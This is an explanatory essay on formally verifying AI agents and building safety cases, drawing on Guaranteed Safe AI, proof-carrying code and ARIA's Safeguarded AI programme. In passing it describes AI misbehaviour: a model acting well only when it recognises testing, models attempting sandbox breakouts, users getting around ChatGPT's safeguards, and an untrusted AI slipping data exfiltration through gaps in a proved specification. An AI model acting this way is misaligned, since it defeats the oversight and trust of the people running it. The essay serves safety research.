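Suppose a small network helps the shop decide whether a photograph shows a damaged item. A solver proves that the label is constant within each of the cells that receive 90% of customers' photographs, and people confirm that those labels are right. Another 8% of photographs fall in cells where sampling shows that the network mislabels 5% of them. The solver reaches no answer for the remaining 2%, so the shop cautiously counts them all as errors. The estimated error rate is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02, or 2.4%.

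Now suppose the shop starts selling glassware, and the undecided cells receive 10% of photographs while the proved ones receive 82%. All the proofs remain valid, but the estimate rises to 10.4%.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues demonstrated the method on simplified cases. The main difficulties were the lack of correctly labelled data and the number of cells. For images, there are so many cells that an engineer has to estimate from a sample of them. For an agent, an engineer would also have to define "the same request" in numbers, which is an unsolved problem.

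### Safety cases

Engineers combine proofs, tests and judgements in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes their use in aviation and nuclear power and recommends them for advanced AI. An engineer breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and supports each with suitable evidence. The shop's claim that it rarely refunds unverified customers might break down as follows.

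| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor blocks every refund without a successful check on record | Proof |
| No other route leads to the payment service | Inspection of permissions, and attempts to get around the monitor |
| A successful check means that the customer is genuine | Measured error rate of the identity check |
| The agent rarely proposes a forbidden refund | Test runs sampled from real conversations |

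Proof supports one of the four lines, the one that would be hardest to support by testing. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar document, a "reliability case", which engineers update as the system changes. For the shop, a new language model invalidates only the last line, while a new payment service may affect the first two.

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

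*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) lists the main safeguards, which include penalising models that exploit their tests, attacking the models' sandboxes to find gaps, keeping unalterable records of the models' actions, and automatically pausing a run when a live monitor detects a dangerous action. None of these is a proof, but some would suit one. For example, the software that pauses a run after an alarm is a small conventional program, although deciding which actions deserve an alarm requires judgement.

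By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes and reach the internet. Failed attempts are useful evidence, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them because they aren't a random sample of what a later, more capable model might try.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider tests and experience, with some analysis, sufficient for systems of modest importance. As the stakes rise, they want more of the evidence to come from analysing the program, including formal methods that show the absence of faults, with tests mainly supporting the assumptions behind that analysis. This requires a thorough understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for current AI because developers produce its behaviour through training and can't inspect the reasons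 for it. They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can analyse.

Some guards need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which usually takes another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing simpler or differently designed guards around that guard, until the outermost layer is conventional software. Other researchers hope to guarantee the safety of the AI itself, an approach called "Guaranteed Safe AI", but Bloomfield and Rushby consider those proposals speculative.

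## Could a whole AI agent ever be proved safe?

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI want proofs about what an AI system causes in the world, which goes well beyond proofs about its tool calls. The fullest account is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests alone can't justify trust in very capable systems. Evaluators spent months examining ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

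### World model, specification and verifier

The proposed guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

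For the shop's refund gate, the world model is the table of two states, the specification is G(refund → O verified), and the verifier is the model checker. Dalrymple and colleagues want to do the same for rules such as "the agent never causes a person to be harmed". They would need a formal definition of harm and a world model that can link an injury to a message on a screen.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the rule instead of a proof that the rule can never be broken. The verifier must approve every output before it takes effect, so the approach doesn't depend on how the AI was trained or whether anyone can interpret it.

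Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of their levels.

| Component | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a black-box simulator trained on data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the rule holds in every possible world |
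| Specification (0–7) | 2: English text that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

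They consider a verifier strong enough only if it reaches level 8, where it can calculate how much it hasn't yet covered. The compliance tests by Rabanser and colleagues, in which GPT-4o applied written rules, would be at about level 2 for both specification and verifier. The shop's gate reaches level 9 for its verifier, since the model checker shows that a breach is impossible in the model. But its specification is only at level 3. Most of the difficulty of proving a whole agent safe lies in getting the specification from level 3 to level 7.

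### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Dalrymple and colleagues say a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its whole approach on proofs being easier to check than to find. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, so people can check its proofs and use them without trusting its motives.

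In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people write the specification with help from AI. The AI then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A simple checker examines the proof, and the computer runs the program only if the proof is valid. George Necula introduced this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to hardware, so that graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a valid proof.

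They expect most programs running under this scheme wouldn't be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. Instead, AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this for a network that had learned to add numbers. The proof covers all numbers, including those the network never saw in training. He calls it a toy example, and nobody has shown how to do the same for a skill like handling an angry customer.

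The argument about checking is correct, but it applies only to the proof. Suppose the shop asks an untrusted AI to write its refund software and prove that it obeys the refund rule. The AI could supply software that obeys the rule but also sends every customer's address to a stranger, and the proof would still pass because the rule doesn't mention addresses.

An honest programmer fills gaps in a specification with common sense, but a hostile one exploits them. The less the shop trusts the AI, the more complete the specification has to be. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise a similar problem, that a measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system starts optimising for it.

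### Nobody can model a human body this well

Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The AI would have to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

Biologists are very far from having such a model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a minimal set of genes. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells, and an infection can last for weeks. Even a perfect model would need data on the body's starting condition. In 2024, a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on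 the state of the person's cells. They propose to infer that state from data and allow cautiously for what remains unknown.

A more practical option is to choose a smaller problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of known sequences, the machine only has to compare each order with the list, and the proof doesn't involve any biology. This would be a useful safeguard, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

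Another reply is to make the model conservative by requiring the rule to hold for every action people might take within a defined set. This works for the refund gate.

Formal verification fails when the rule is about harm. Suppose the agent tells a customer, "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday." If the verifier's model of the customer allows any reaction, one possible reaction is to wait for the courier and attack him. The verifier would therefore reject this message and every other, and only a silent agent would pass. To let the agent speak, an engineer has to exclude some reactions, and the proof then depends on an assumption about how people behave.

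### How much a probability helps

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. By the 3/n rule, supporting that rate would take about 300,000 independent observations without an error. Even then, an attacker could steer the system towards the cases that the model gets wrong. A probabilistic guarantee is more realistic than an absolute one, but its error rate has to come from the kind of testing that the proof was meant to improve on.

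Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. That doesn't mean people could use the model for a proof, which would have to cover every plan, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and easy to interpret.

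They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which is a good reason to write one. But they also say that if no model is accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure that it does. Medicine shows that useful assurance is possible without such a model. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI companies to prove safety to a regulator as drug companies do, but drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which measure what happens to patients without predicting it from a complete model of the body.

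### Matching the proof to the machine

A proof about a DNA machine applies to a description of the machine, so the buyer also needs to know that the circuits inside match the description and that nobody has added a secret way around the check. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can check even less, because they can't see which program is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

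Proponents of such proofs propose extending them downwards, from software to processors and sensors, and building devices that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. Each extra layer removes some ways of attacking the system. But engineers still have to inspect and measure the lowest layer, because no theorem can establish that a factory made a chip correctly.

They also recommend checking during operation whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. If it doesn't, a simpler backup controller takes over, because just switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. This helps only when the mismatch is visible, and it wasn't in the case of the shop's double refund.

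Imperfect models are still useful. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers did this without proving that any bridge would stand. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position on AI in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a portfolio, so the dispute is mostly about the strongest promises. The critics are right about those promises, because although the replies work for rules about a system's own actions, none yet supports a guarantee that an agent talking to the public will never harm anyone.

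### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let AI control systems such as energy networks only under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped that working examples would build agreement that powerful AI should always operate behind such a gatekeeper.

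ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent models had all exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the necessary capabilities would arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. One reason it gave was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

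Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, she says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million has gone to open-source tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. She hopes to extend the work to areas such as transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme ends in late 2027.

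ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, focuses for now on cybersecurity. It seeks three to six teams to build important security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA includes the attackers because the specification may be incomplete, the designers may have overlooked a way to attack the component, or their assumptions may fail in practice.

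The call covers only attacks that work by sending data to a computer. It excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, compromising suppliers, or reading secrets from a device's physical signals. ARIA estimates that these "pure cyber" attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so by that estimate the proofs would not address most of the cost.

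In late November 2026, ARIA's *Funding* page still listed the call as open. On the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA said only that it would announce the successful teams in the coming months, so there are no results to judge yet. ARIA changed course, but not because it had found whole-agent proofs impossible. The experiments it is now funding, however, will mainly show whether AI can help verify software components, and will reveal little about whether anyone can verify an agent's effects on people.

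### Giving agents more structure

Some researchers have more modest aims. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI* (2024) is a roadmap that was followed by a position paper on the same subject at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It recommends formal analysis throughout an agent's development and testing. It also proposes language-model agents that learn a company's data and procedures so that its experts can use formal tools without long training. A shop manager could then ask for a check on the refund rule without knowing temporal logic, though someone would still have to catch errors in translating the request into logic.

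In their research agenda of September 2026, Barke and Murali accept that agents aren't deterministic. They compare a language model's random choices to those of a thread scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which task runs next. Programmers can't predict every decision the scheduler makes, but they can rely on it because it may choose only within fixed limits.

Many of the limits proposed for agents concern permissions. For example, a sub-agent should never have a permission that its parent lacked when it created the sub-agent, and no agent should use a permission after someone has revoked it. Software can check both rules against a record of events.

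Other proposals are harder to check, such as the rule that text from an untrusted web page shouldn't affect the agent's output. An engineer has to compare runs that differ only in that text and account for the agent's random choices, because a single run doesn't show what the agent would have done with different text. Barke and Murali also want rules about belief, such as one forbidding an agent to act on a conclusion that later evidence has contradicted. They mark some of these as speculative. Even if all of them worked, they would make an agent easier to control but wouldn't guarantee that its advice is good.

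### When proofs become cheap

Formal verification used to require years of expert labour. ARIA reports that the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The verified compiler CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

AI is rapidly reducing the effort that formal verification takes. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, each of which requires a language model to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs. If a reliable checker has accepted a proof, readers don't have to trust the AI's reasoning.

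They do have to read the theorem. Mathematicians mostly agree on what terms such as "prime number" mean, and a theorem about them doesn't change when a company updates its software. The shop, by contrast, has to define "verified" for itself and revise its model whenever the payment service changes. In the benchmark, the AI received the specification as part of the task, so the success rates measure only the work done after the specification is written.

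Suppose a verified component takes ten months of work on the specification and 90 months on the proof. If AI cuts the work on the proof by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 months to 10.9. The specification then accounts for 92% of the work, and another hundredfold cut to the proof would save less than a month. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specification too. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

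Proofs that are quick to produce can also help people find mistakes in a specification. An engineer can test whether the rule excludes a known fraud and still lets an honest customer get a refund. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI generate cases where two proposed specifications give different results. For the gift-card rule described earlier, such a case could show the shop's manager that the formula leaves out the word "existing".

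Making proofs easier to produce therefore weakens the case for leaving small, critical components unverified, and makes it practical to repeat a proof after every software update. It helps much less with a rule like "never harm a customer", because a definition of harm and a reliable model of people are still missing. AI might help develop those too, but a proof checker can't verify that they are correct.

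Some choices in a specification have no correct answer. A lower limit on automatic refunds protects the shop from fraud but makes more honest customers wait for a manager. Ammann lists such trade-offs among her programme's open problems and wants research into how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable.
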